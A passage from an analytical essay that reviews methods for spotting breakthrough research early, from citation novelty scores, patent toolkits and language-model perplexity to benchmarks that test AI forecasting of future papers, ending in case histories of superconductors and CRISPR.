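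This advantage appeared only from the fourth year. During the first three, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake the others. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor 18 per cent lower, and were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own. An analyst who ranked papers by two years of citations, or by the prestige of their journals, would therefore have underrated many of the most novel ones.

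Both studies examined papers whose outcomes were already known. But the data needed to calculate the scores is available almost as soon as a paper is published, so anyone could score this year's papers now and check the outcomes later.

### Sleeping beauties

Some papers, which bibliometricians call sleeping beauties, attract almost no citations for years or decades and then become important. For example, it took many decades before physicists heavily cited the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen.

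In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a score for this pattern that needs no arbitrary threshold for how long a paper must sleep. It uses a straight line from the paper's citation count in its year of publication to its count in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, the calculation subtracts the actual count from the line's value and divides the result by the actual count (or by 1, if the count is 0). The score is the sum of these figures.

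Suppose a paper receives 1 citation a year for ten years and 21 in the eleventh. The line from its first year to its peak rises by 2 a year, so the gaps between the line and the paper's yearly citations are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and the score is 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 1 to 21 over the same period stays on the line and scores 0. In their first five years, the sleeping paper collects 5 citations and the steady one 25.

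A third paper receives 1 citation a year for ever. For ten years its record is identical to the sleeping beauty's, so a forecaster who uses only citation counts cannot tell them apart during that time. The score doesn't help, because nobody can calculate it until the sleeping beauty has woken up.

The way a paper connects existing concepts might also be an early sign. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, built networks of scientific concepts from 34 million papers, linking two concepts when a paper first mentioned both. They looked for papers whose new link closed a loop of concepts around a gap that no paper had yet filled. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, a puzzle about finding a route through a network. Computing with DNA was already connected to that problem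 through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman closed the loop by linking the two directly, and about two years passed before another paper made a link across the middle.

Only 0.84 per cent of papers opened such a gap. They received fewer citations than others over five years but more over twenty, and had 57 per cent higher odds of reaching the top 1 per cent than papers with no new pair of concepts. They also scored higher on the sleeping beauty index. Papers that linked two concepts for the first time without opening a gap were not clearly more likely to reach the top 1 per cent, which suggests that the shape of the network helps predict impact beyond novelty alone.

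An analyst could in principle spot a gap-opening paper when it appears, but the test was retrospective. The concept labels came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database created long after most of the papers, and labels chosen in hindsight may favour subjects that later became important. The team found similar results for citations and disruption using concepts taken directly from the text, so this is a smaller worry. The differences are modest, with an average advantage of 2.1 percentile points on the CD index.

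### Waiting for the first citations

If the information available when a patent or paper first appears is weak, an analyst can wait for a few citations and look at where they come from. Érdi, Makovi and colleagues did this for US patents in *Prediction of Emerging Technologies* (2012). They divided the patents into 36 broad technical categories and gave each patent a profile showing how its citations from later patents were spread across those categories. A citation counted for less if the citing patent had a long reference list, and citations from the patent's own category did not count. Software then grouped patents with similar profiles, and the team treated a new group that split off over time as a candidate for a new field.

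Their test used class 442, for fabrics, which the US patent office created in 1997 and moved existing patents into. Using only data up to the start of 1991, the software sorted patents in agriculture, food and textiles into seven groups, one of which matched the future class closely (a correlation of 0.91).

That shows that citations can reveal a boundary between technologies six years before the patent office draws it, but not that they can reveal a new technology. When the patent office created class 442, it was reorganising an established subject. By 1991 there were already 2,815 patents that would later belong to the class, or 15 per cent of the patents in that category. From then until the end of 1999 the class grew by about 5 per cent a year, against 3.5 per cent for the whole category.

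Érdi and colleagues also tested only one category, which they chose partly because they knew it contained a new class. They did not count the groups that looked equally distinct but never became a class, so the method's precision is unknown. They call the result a proof of concept and say that experts should check any small group the software proposes. The method can only assess patents after they have been cited, because it ignores those with no citations from other categories. This excluded 59 per cent of the patents in the 1991 data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that a patent is most likely to be cited about 15 months after its grant, but citations can keep arriving for much longer, some of them from new fields.

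DELPHI, a system built at MIT, applies a similar idea to papers. Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, trained it on a network of papers, authors and institutions from 42 biotechnology-related journals, covering 1980 to 2019. It learns how a paper's connections grow in its first years, including how quickly the paper spreads beyond its own community. A paper counts as a success if, five years after publication, it ranks in the top 5 per cent on a measure of network centrality adjusted for its age.

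In a blinded retrospective test, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* overstates this as all 20, and reports that DELPHI sometimes identified them within a year of publication. DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60 per cent of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would have missed.

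The 19 out of 20 figure measures recall, and a system that flags 5 per cent of all papers still leaves its user with a long list. DELPHI also covers only 42 journals, among them *The Lancet* and *Blood*, so it assesses only work that editors of established journals have already accepted.

A model trained on past success may also learn to favour famous authors and universities. Weis accepts this danger and says that designers must keep their models from relying on such signals. He hopes that DELPHI will be fairer than citation counts and impact factors, which people can manipulate. He also says that it "isn't exactly predicting the future" but extracting signals from data that already exist. This is a fair description of recognising important work early, but a much smaller claim than foreseeing a breakthrough.

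Weis and Jacobson made one forecast that could be proved wrong. They named 50 papers from 2018, on subjects such as DNA nanorobots for treating cancer and lithium-oxygen batteries, that they expected to reach the top 5 per cent by 2023. Picking papers at random would have got two or three right. Comparing how many succeeded with how many a plain citation count would have correctly picked is a better test of DELPHI than the 20 historic cases.

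### Toolkits aimed at disruption

The methods so far look for influence. The UK's patent office tried to detect disruption itself, by which it meant a fundamentally new technology that gives people capabilities they did not have before. Buchanan and Corken (2010), in *A toolkit for the systematic analysis of patent data*, describe how the office began with light-emitting polymers, plastics that glow when a current passes through them, and looked for patterns in their early patents. The resulting toolkit combines six indicators:

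- the shape of the curve of patent filings
- the arrival of new inventors
- the mix of universities, companies and other applicants
- the size of applicants' patent portfolios
- the spread of technical classes
- citations, including those to scientific papers.

A score above 50 per cent indicates disruptive potential. Somebody has to propose a technology for the toolkit to assess. The technology must have no more than about 2,000 patents, and its patenting must have grown faster than patenting in general for at least two years. Buchanan and Corken set the thresholds using eight technologies and then tested the toolkit on five more.

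| Technology | Year of the data | Label | Score (%) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | 1973 | Disruptive | 74 | Training |
| Cyclonic vacuum cleaners | 1998 | Disruptive | 68 | Training |
| RFID transponders | 1988 | Disruptive | 63 | Training |
| Analogue-to-digital conversion | 1965 | Disruptive | 58 | Training |
| Fibre-reinforced plastics | 1965 | Disruptive | 53 | Training |
| Optical fibres | 1971 | Incremental | 47 | Training |
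| Immobilised enzymes | 1971 | Incremental | 37 | Training |
| Microwave heating | 1969 | Disruptive | 32 | Training |
| Laparoscopic surgery | 1991 | Disruptive | 63 | Test |
| Computer systems based on biological models | 1989 | Disruptive | 53 | Test |
| Optical recording | 1977 | Mixed | 47 | Test |
| Seismology | 1953 | Incremental | 42 | Test |
| Lasers | 1980 | Incremental | 32 | Test |

All four test technologies with a clear label fell on the correct side of 50. Guessing would achieve that one time in sixteen, so this is slight evidence that the toolkit works. The training results are weaker evidence, because 13 measures give a designer many ways to fit eight cases. Even then the toolkit failed on microwave heating, which Buchanan and Corken first list as disruptive but later count as not disruptive.

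The highest score, for flash memory, is strange because it comes from a 1973 data set, and Toshiba's engineers did not present flash memory until 1984. The patents in that set must cover something else, probably earlier kinds of computer memory, which a search by patent class and keyword can easily pick up.

Hindsight affected the labels and the dates too. Some labels came from Wikipedia. Laser technology is labelled incremental, although Buchanan and Corken say that particular uses of lasers may have been disruptive. To choose the year for each test, they compared a year's patent filings with the following year's, which an analyst at the time could not have done. They left out the thresholds and scoring details for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. They acknowledge that a thorough test would require applying the toolkit to current technologies and then monitoring them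 for years.

A newer proposal starts from Christensen's theory of disruption. In *Conceptualizing disruptive innovation paths, patent zero and patent-data based operationalization*, Martini, Tietze and colleagues (2024) divide a disruption into five phases and try to match each to a pattern in patents. They call the disruptor's first patent that clearly relates to its innovation "patent zero". It should have little prior art, broad claims and protection in many countries. Their long-term aim is an automatic early-warning system.

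Finding patent zero proved difficult even for well-known disruptions. In a talk on the project, Martini (2025) went through ten examples associated with Christensen's theory and found a possible first patent for five. Amazon's online bookselling and regional jets each seemed to involve a combination of several patents. She found none for boxed beef, McDonald's and an online law school. Christensen's disruptions are often new ways of doing business, which may leave nothing to patent.

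Some of the five candidates are also doubtful. The patent for Intuit's accounting program QuickBooks dates from 1999, years after the program went on sale. For SQL database software, Martini chose a patent from 1993, though IBM's researchers had devised the SQL language in the 1970s. That patent had little prior art, as expected, but a low CD score. Martini suggests that the CD index may not be sufficient to identify patent zero. Another possible explanation is that the 1993 patent did not start a new technology. She describes the results as promising but notes the small sample and the need for a better way to identify patent zero.

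Dotsika and Watkins (2017), in *Identifying potentially disruptive trends by means of keyword network analysis*, used publications instead. They linked keywords that occur together in seven fields: 3D printing, big data, Bitcoin, cloud technologies, the internet of things, online courses and social media. Potentially disruptive trends within these fields tended to be keywords that had few direct links but were only a few steps from all the others. Dotsika and Watkins wanted to forecast trends within fields already known to be disruptive, so their results cannot show whether an unfamiliar field will prove disruptive.

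### Choosing cases by their outcome

Studying only successes is a natural way to start learning what disruptive technologies look like, but it is a mistake to treat a feature as a sign of disruption just because those technologies share it.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be disruptive, and that 9 of those 10 attracted many new inventors early on. If 10 per cent of the other 990 also did, there are 99 false alarms, and a flag based on new inventors has a precision of 9/108, or 8 per cent, which is eight times the base rate. If 90 per cent of the others did, there are 891 false alarms, and the precision is 9/900, or 1 per cent, which is no better than chance. Someone who studied only the ten disruptive technologies would see the same 9 out of 10 in both cases.

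Adding a few failures helps, but the share of disruptive technologies in the test must also resemble what a forecaster will face. The UK toolkit was built and tested on 14 technologies, including some incremental ones, but nine were disruptive. In a real search, the proportion would be tiny. A sound test would score every technology that met the entry conditions in a given year, including forgotten ones.

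### When "breakthrough" means the most-cited tenth

Tests on thousands of patents avoid this problem, but they need a label that a computer can assign to every patent, and researchers usually use citations. *Early screening of potential breakthrough technologies with enhanced interpretability* (Choi, Yoon and Lee, 2024) used 35,376 US drug patents granted from 2000 to 2009. Its model, PatentHAN, predicts from a patent's claims whether the patent will be a "potential breakthrough technology", meaning roughly the most-cited tenth. Three citations in three years are enough to qualify, and about 3,500 of the patents did.

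The table shows the results, with the CSI calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Period after grant | Citations needed | Share of patents (%) | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | CSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 10 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 16.8 | 14 |
| 5 years | 7 | 8 | 91.7 | 50.6 | 14.6 | 13 |
| 10 years | 18 | 12 | 88.6 | 53.8 | 22.1 | 19 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise an accuracy of around 89 per cent, but a program that called every patent marginal would have been right 90, 92 and 88 per cent of the time. Precision is a better measure of the model's ability. About half the patents it flagged were in the most-cited group, four to six times the base rate, which is impressive for a forecast from the text of the claims alone. However, the model missed about four in five of the most-cited patents.

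The model might do worse on new patents, because the training and test cases came from the same years, as in ETO's test of its neural network. The model could learn from patents granted in 2009 and then "predict" the fate of one granted in 2000.

The label also depends on how many years of citations are counted. A patent for treating eye conditions with polypeptides received 2 citations in three years, 6 in five and 21 in ten, so it was marginal over the two shorter periods and a potential breakthrough over the longest. Another received 7 citations in its first three years and 3 more in the next seven, so its label changed from potential breakthrough to marginal. Neither citation history shows whether the patent displaced an existing treatment.

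### How much a paper surprises a language model

A language model gives a probability to each successive word (strictly, each fragment of a word), and can therefore measure how unexpected a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the loss that AI companies track during pretraining:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, propose that an abstract with high perplexity is likely to contain a surprising idea.

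A paper is less surprising to a model that was trained on it, so the team scored only papers published after each model's training data ended. For Meta's Llama-3-8B and two versions of the open model OLMo, these were papers from April 2023 onwards, and for a DeepSeek model, papers from June 2023 onwards. The team used the much older GPT-2 to score 297,101 papers published from 2018 to 2020 with known review times. This is a better safeguard against leakage than most studies of this kind have, but some papers circulate as preprints long before a journal publishes them, so a model may have been trained on the preprint.

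The team asked 11 scientists to name surprising and unsurprising papers, and collected 33 papers from three lists of 2024 highlights. The papers' average perplexities under Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Named as surprising by scientists | 13.20 |
| *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* findings of the year | 12.19 |
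| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs of the year | 11.02 |
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| Review articles | 8.97 |

Celebrated papers had higher perplexity, but so did papers that journals later retracted. The sample included 327 retracted research articles, about ten times the number of papers on the three lists. The average for the *Nature* papers was in the top 18 per cent of the 1.78 million papers scored, so an analyst who used that average as the cutoff would have had about 320,000 papers to read.

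Surprising work also divided editors and reviewers. In the natural and social sciences, each extra unit of perplexity on a logarithmic scale was associated with at least 1.72 times the odds of a paper appearing in the top 5 per cent of journals, and at least 1.65 times the odds of it appearing in the bottom 5 per cent. Among 8,005 conference papers studied separately, average review scores rose with perplexity, but for some models the correlation was as low as 0.03, which accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation. In the arts and humanities, papers with higher perplexity appeared in less prestigious journals and received fewer citations.

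Zhang and Evans conclude that perplexity can forecast the reception and ultimate influence of scientific ideas. Their evidence on reception is good, but they could not yet test ultimate influence because the papers behind those results were at most about two years old. In leading journals, the more surprising papers received fewer early citations. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for novel papers, which later caught up, but papers that never catch up would probably start the same way.

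Unusual wording may account for part of a paper's perplexity score. When the team replaced up to ten words of an abstract with synonyms, its perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. That is reassuring, but a shift of half a standard deviation would move a typical paper to about the 69th percentile of a normal distribution. High-perplexity papers also used words such as "unprecedented" and "paradigm" more often, which may reflect self-promotion as much as the research.

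Zhang and Evans acknowledge that surprise alone cannot predict success, and that their method may miss a breakthrough that lies in a technique or data set rather than in the ideas an abstract describes. They also warn that leakage will become harder to avoid as companies keep updating their models. Many authors now draft abstracts with language models, whose prose is easy for other language models to predict, so the abstract of a surprising result could appear unsurprising.

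## Language models and other systems that forecast future research

A language model can measure how surprising a paper is only once the paper exists. Other systems try to predict what researchers will publish next, and developers test these systems in similar ways. They choose a cutoff date, give the system only literature from before it, and ask it for future topics, links between concepts or whole papers. They then compare the answers with what researchers published after the cutoff. This later literature usually already exists at the time of the test, so developers don't have to wait for results.

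### Materials and concepts that had not yet met

In an early example, *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained software on 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words appear near one another. The software gave each word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, and words used in similar contexts got similar lists. Because the names of materials are also words, the team could rank materials by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some high-ranking materials had never appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one, and the team treated these as predictions.

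To test the method on past research, the team trained it 18 times, each time on abstracts published before a different year between 2001 and 2018. From each run they took the 50 highest-ranked unstudied materials. On average, these were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in a study of thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer, because a materials scientist would already know to look for a band gap.

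A prediction counted as correct if anyone studied the material as a thermoelectric, even if it performed badly. The team also compared calculated power factors, one component of thermoelectric performance. Among predictions from the full data, the ten highest-ranked materials with calculated values had an average power factor 3.6 times that of the other candidates.

Of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009, one, CuGaTe2, was the subject of a 2012 paper and became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers did not suggest two others until eight or nine years after they would have entered the list. Nobody had studied the last two by 2019, and both contain expensive or toxic elements. The team already knew these outcomes when it chose this cutoff year for closer study. Its list from the full data, headed by Li2CuSb, was a forecast about materials that its corpus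 had never linked to thermoelectrics.

The method can rank a material for a use only if the literature already names both. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the method finds "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn and colleagues set the more general task of forecasting whether two given AI concepts will share the title or abstract of a future paper. They built a network of over 64,000 concepts from more than 100,000 AI papers, linking concepts that had appeared together. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) describes the competition based on this work, in which entrants made their forecasts from the network for 1994 to 2017. The best of the ten methods Krenn and colleagues compared used network features chosen by people, and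 it beat systems that learned everything from the data.

The network's 64,719 concepts form about 2.1 billion possible pairs. A popular concept such as "neural network" will gain new links every year, whatever happens in the field, so a method can do well by favouring popular concepts. A correct forecast shows only that two terms will appear together in an abstract, not that the combination will work. The network also cannot include a concept that nobody has named yet.

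### Writing the next year's papers

Language models can propose ideas in full sentences, which makes their forecasts richer but harder to score. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets seven forecasting tasks using 97,820 AI papers. Papers from October 2023 to September 2024 are used for training, and those from the following year for testing. Five of the tasks are to predict a single paper's content, its authors, the works it will build on, its citations in the first year, and the earlier works that later papers will combine it with. The other two are to predict changes in the shares of 202 topics and of pairs of topics.

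In the first task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the works that most influenced a future paper, then generates a title and abstract for that paper. A second model rates their similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10.

| Text compared with the real paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential works, picked at random | 4.31 |
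| GPT-4o's forecast | 4.71 |
| GPT-5's forecast | 5.64 |
| GPT-5's forecast, with tools to search earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

Copying one of the works in the prompt would have scored 4.31, so the best system closed about 27 per cent of the gap between that score and a perfect forecast. A real forecaster would also not have had the list of influential works. In a separate task, systems had to guess those works from the authors and earlier literature. When allowed as many guesses as there were correct answers, the best system found about 7 per cent of them.

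Past trends were only modestly useful for predicting how topics' shares would change. Extending each topic's trend in a straight line explained 15 per cent of the variation in those changes, and the best simple method explained 17 per cent. Ajith and colleagues did not try more elaborate models on this task.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write research proposals, using papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It has 2,823 training cases from 2024 and 819 test cases from 2025. In each case, a model receives a research question and up to five earlier papers. Software finds the ten 2025 papers most similar to the model's proposal, a language model rates how well each one matches, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score. Training raised the average score of the largest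 model tested from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100.

Much of that score came from the question. Before training, the same model scored 62.6 with only the question and 51.3 with only the earlier papers. Wang and colleagues had derived each question from the 2025 paper itself, using a prompt meant to keep the paper's main ideas out. The model therefore did not have to choose the question, although that choice is a large part of research.

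*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark that covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, for 624 episodes in total. In each episode, a system reads the topic's recent literature and proposes five ideas without being given a question. A language model then checks whether any paper from roughly the next four months matches an idea's problem and method closely enough. Systems did best when they first condensed the recent papers into a paragraph and forecast from that.

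| Model, forecasting from a summary | Episodes with at least one match (%) | Proposed ideas matched (%) | Breadth of ideas (0 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | 29.7 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9 | 52.8 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4 | 55.3 | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2 | 17.2 | not assessed |

There was a hit in 95 per cent of episodes, but the average topic had 313 later papers that could supply a match. None of the 21 systems tested was a simple baseline that repeated ideas from the latest papers, so it is hard to say how much of the success required foresight.

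Questions about specific events leave less room for vague answers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would produce an advance 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no". Its predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late.

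The gap between the first two results matters for foresight. A multiple-choice question contains the right approach, and the model only has to recognise it. When GPT-5.4 had to devise an approach itself, its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with the approach that worked, although many were technically plausible.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the models. In a test on 100 AI-related advances, people answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o, given the same evidence, answered 52.5 per cent correctly. The participants skipped events they recognised, but some may have partly remembered others. Stronger models than any in these benchmarks have since appeared, so current systems may do better.

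### Why matching rewards the mainstream

All these scores depend on what other researchers chose to do. A good idea counts as a failure if nobody took it up, or if somebody did so only after the test period. Broad ideas have an advantage because each later paper is more likely to match them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 313 later papers has a 1 per cent chance of matching a broad idea and a 0.01 per cent chance of matching a narrow, unusual one. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.99^313, or 96 per cent, for the broad idea and about 3 per cent for the narrow one, even if the narrow idea is better.

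Li and colleagues found signs of this. They had a language model rate the breadth of 832 forecasts without seeing any later papers. The two Qwen2.5 models, which scored best, proposed much broader ideas than GPT-4.1. Across all the rated forecasts, about 21 per cent of the narrowest matched a later paper, compared with 41 per cent of the broadest. They could not determine how much of the Qwen2.5 models' lead came from breadth, because the models also differed in other ways. The lead shrank only slightly under a stricter matching rule, but a broad idea can pass that rule too.

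Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their proposal score. They write that it rewards "mainstream or incremental research directions", which dominate the leading conferences, and that an original proposal that nobody later pursued can score unfairly low. They therefore also asked graduate students to compare their model's proposals with ones derived from published papers. The students preferred the model's proposals in 25 cases and the paper-derived ones in 25, and called 10 a tie. This is good evidence that the model's proposals were sensible, but the students could not tell which would prove disruptive.

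Other systems try to predict which existing papers will matter. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ranked 3,200 AI preprints in three subfields by a mixture of citations, software popularity and online attention. Leading language models, including GPT-5.2, did not reliably pick out the high-impact papers. The correlation between their rankings and the measured one was usually below 0.25 and sometimes close to 0.

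FAME, the system that Ding and colleagues built, reached average correlations above 0.5. It places each paper at a point z in an abstract space and tracks the centre μ of each topic as it moves over time. If μ′ is the direction in which the topic is moving, a new paper's score is

score = cosine of the angle between (z − μ) and μ′.

If the topic is moving east, a paper directly east of the centre scores 1, one to the north-east 0.71, one to the north 0 and one to the west −1. FAME therefore forecasts success for papers that are ahead of their field in the direction it is already moving. A paper that will later turn the field north scores 0 unless the model has already learned the new direction. FAME is another momentum forecast that also takes direction into account, and it works because most papers that quickly become popular fit their field's direction.

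The impact measure also favours such papers. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss sleeping beauties. It probably did, because highly novel papers collect citations slowly and the papers they studied were recent.

The bias could also grow if such systems begin to guide research. Ajith and colleagues had their models generate a year of artificial AI papers, adding each day's output to the literature that the next day's papers built on. The artificial papers were less varied than the real ones from that year. They also became less novel over time, mainly because they came to resemble earlier artificial papers.

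Scoring ideas by results is one way to reduce the dependence on popularity. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would do better on public leaderboards, and small models matched or beat leading ones after training. An unfashionable idea can win such a comparison, but somebody must already have proposed it, and a leaderboard measures progress on an existing problem. Agreement with the mainstream is the right target for forecasting continued growth, and it is a bias only when someone presents the score as evidence of originality.

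### When the forecaster has read the future

Information leakage is a greater danger with language models than with the formulas that forecast the growth of research clusters, because a model's training data may include the papers it is supposed to predict. Li and colleagues point out that restricting the input to old literature does not solve this. Telling a model to ignore everything after 2024 does not remove what it has learned.

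The usual safeguard, as in the work on perplexity, is to test a model only on papers published after its training data ended, but this limits how far ahead it can forecast in the test. GPT-5.4's knowledge ends in August 2025 and the last events in CUSP date from March 2026, so its forecasts reached at most seven months ahead, far less than the warning time that FUSE was meant to provide.

Testers can also check whether a model is relying on memory by comparing its results from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-5.4 scored only 3.8 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions about events after its cutoff than on those about earlier events. In the tests by Ajith and colleagues, GPT-5.2, whose training overlapped with the test period, did no better than GPT-5. Both results suggest that the models gained little from recall.

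Later information can also leak into these tests in other ways. To limit this, Wu and colleagues removed newly coined names from their questions, and Ajith and colleagues fixed each author's publication and citation counts at the date of the paper. FAME has a more serious problem. For a forecast dated June 2024, it learned from older papers labelled with the impact they had achieved by the end of the study. Some of those papers may have become popular only because of something that happened in 2025, so the labels contain information about where the field went. Ding and colleagues gave the language models 30 examples with the same kind of label, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither FAME nor the language models made forecasts that would have been possible at the time. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a strict test would use only the impact known at each cutoff.

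The cleanest way to keep later research out of a model's training data is to train a separate model for each cutoff date, as Tshitoyan and colleagues did. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists such language models, including the TiMaGPT series, with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT's models are as small as the smallest GPT-2, so if one failed to predict a development, the cause might be the model's weakness rather than the difficulty of the forecast.

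Forecasts about events that have not happened yet avoid the problem altogether, and CUSP includes some. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues asked models when the best score would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

### Can a new combination surprise?

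Defenders of these systems could reply that the mainstream bias is in the scores, not necessarily in the ideas. If new technologies are often combinations of known parts, a system that searches the combinations could find something surprising. CuGaTe2 supports this, since its name and the word "thermoelectric" were both in the literature before anyone connected them. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent try two of their model's proposals. One, which chooses among several styles of reasoning, improved accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17 per cent.

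The closest match that Ajith and colleagues show is harder to interpret. A September 2025 paper found a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question can be answered from the supplied text. GPT-5 with search tools proposed nearly the same idea, and its proposal scored 9 out of 10. But its prompt listed earlier papers on signs inside models that a question is unanswerable and on the simple geometry of truth and falsehood in models. Together, those papers come close to suggesting the idea GPT-5 proposed. The system could also search everything published before the real paper appeared, so it had no real lead time.

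*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries need more than a recombination of existing ideas. Its example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, an assumption with no place in classical physics. But Ludwig Boltzmann had already divided energy into finite units in 1877 as a calculating device, and Planck borrowed the method, so his proposal was partly a recombination. A forecaster who had found that combination would still have needed a reason to think the units were more than a calculating device.

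None of these studies reports a system that identified a technology before it displaced an existing approach. CuGaTe2 comes closest, but the ranking that included it dates from years after the discovery, and CuGaTe2 is a better material for an established purpose. AI systems can now produce unexpected results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but this is different from forecasting other people's discoveries.

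In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI system only the knowledge that preceded a transformative discovery and seeing whether it can make the discovery independently. Models suitable for this test have begun to appear. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from before 1913. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915.

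A small experiment shows how hard it could be to interpret a language model's output as a forecast. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model only on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but could not reason its way to a Sun-centred system. Such texts can already contain the idea of a moving Earth, because ancient astronomers discussed it in order to reject it. The experimenters also knew which statements to look for, whereas a forecaster of the time would have had to pick them out from everything else the model wrote.

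## Technologies the counts missed, and booms that came to little

The tests described so far measure how often forecasts fail, and tracing single technologies year by year helps explain why. Six have counts or citation histories detailed enough for this: high-temperature superconductors, CRISPR gene editing, neural networks, graphene, polywater and cold fusion. All six are famous and were chosen with their outcomes known, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

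### Superconductors: nothing to count before 1986

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity at a surprisingly high temperature in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper at IBM's laboratory in Zurich. Their result led to the record-breaking 1987 ceramic on AI Impacts' list of jumps. In *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, Barth and Marx traced the literature on this family of copper oxides using the files of Chemical Abstracts Service, which index papers and patents by compound, so changes in vocabulary don't affect the count. By March 2006 there were about 65,000 articles and patents on the family, only 25 of them from before the discovery.

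In 1985, someone tracking patent and publication trends would have found two dozen documents about obscure ceramics, with nothing to link them to superconductivity. The material in which Bednorz and Müller later found superconductivity already had an entry in the Chemical Abstracts registry by November 1984. Magnesium diboride had been on file for much longer, and chemists had known it for about half a century before researchers found in 2001, largely by chance, that it superconducts at almost 40 K. A bigger database would not have helped, because nobody had measured whether either material superconducts.

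The counts rose quickly once the discovery was known, and output on the copper oxides peaked about four years later. A forecast that extended the curve would have held for a couple of years if made in 1987, but would have been badly wrong if made in 1989. By 2006 yearly output had fallen by 70 to 80 per cent. Because the world's scientific literature had roughly doubled since the discovery, the copper oxides' share of it had fallen to perhaps an eighth of its peak.

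The papers behind this boom were right that the materials superconduct, but after twenty years physicists still had no accepted explanation of how, and many had moved on. Barth and Marx counted mainly basic research, and they warn that databases cover applied work less completely, partly because companies keep it to themselves.

Whether the field seems to have recovered depends on which papers are counted. *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024) counted papers on what superconductors could contribute to the United Nations' goals, and its curve is almost the reverse of the other one. It found at most four papers a year before 1986 and only 44 in 1990, when copper-oxide research was near its height. The yearly count reached 754 in 2015 and then surged. The early counts are probably low partly because the data come from Web of Science, whose main index had no searchable abstracts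 before 1991. Even so, an analyst who followed only the physics would have concluded that interest in superconductors was fading while work on their uses was growing. Several companies now wind copper-oxide tape into magnets for experimental fusion reactors.

### CRISPR: a record in another field

In 1987 Japanese biologists studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* reported oddly regular repeats in the DNA beside it, which they could not explain. Microbiologists later found similar repeats in many other species and in 2002 named them CRISPR. By 2007 researchers had shown that the repeats are part of a bacterial immune system that stores fragments of viral DNA and uses them to recognise and cut the virus when it returns. In 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that it could aim the cutting enzyme at a DNA sequence of its choice, and within months other laboratories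 were editing human cells.

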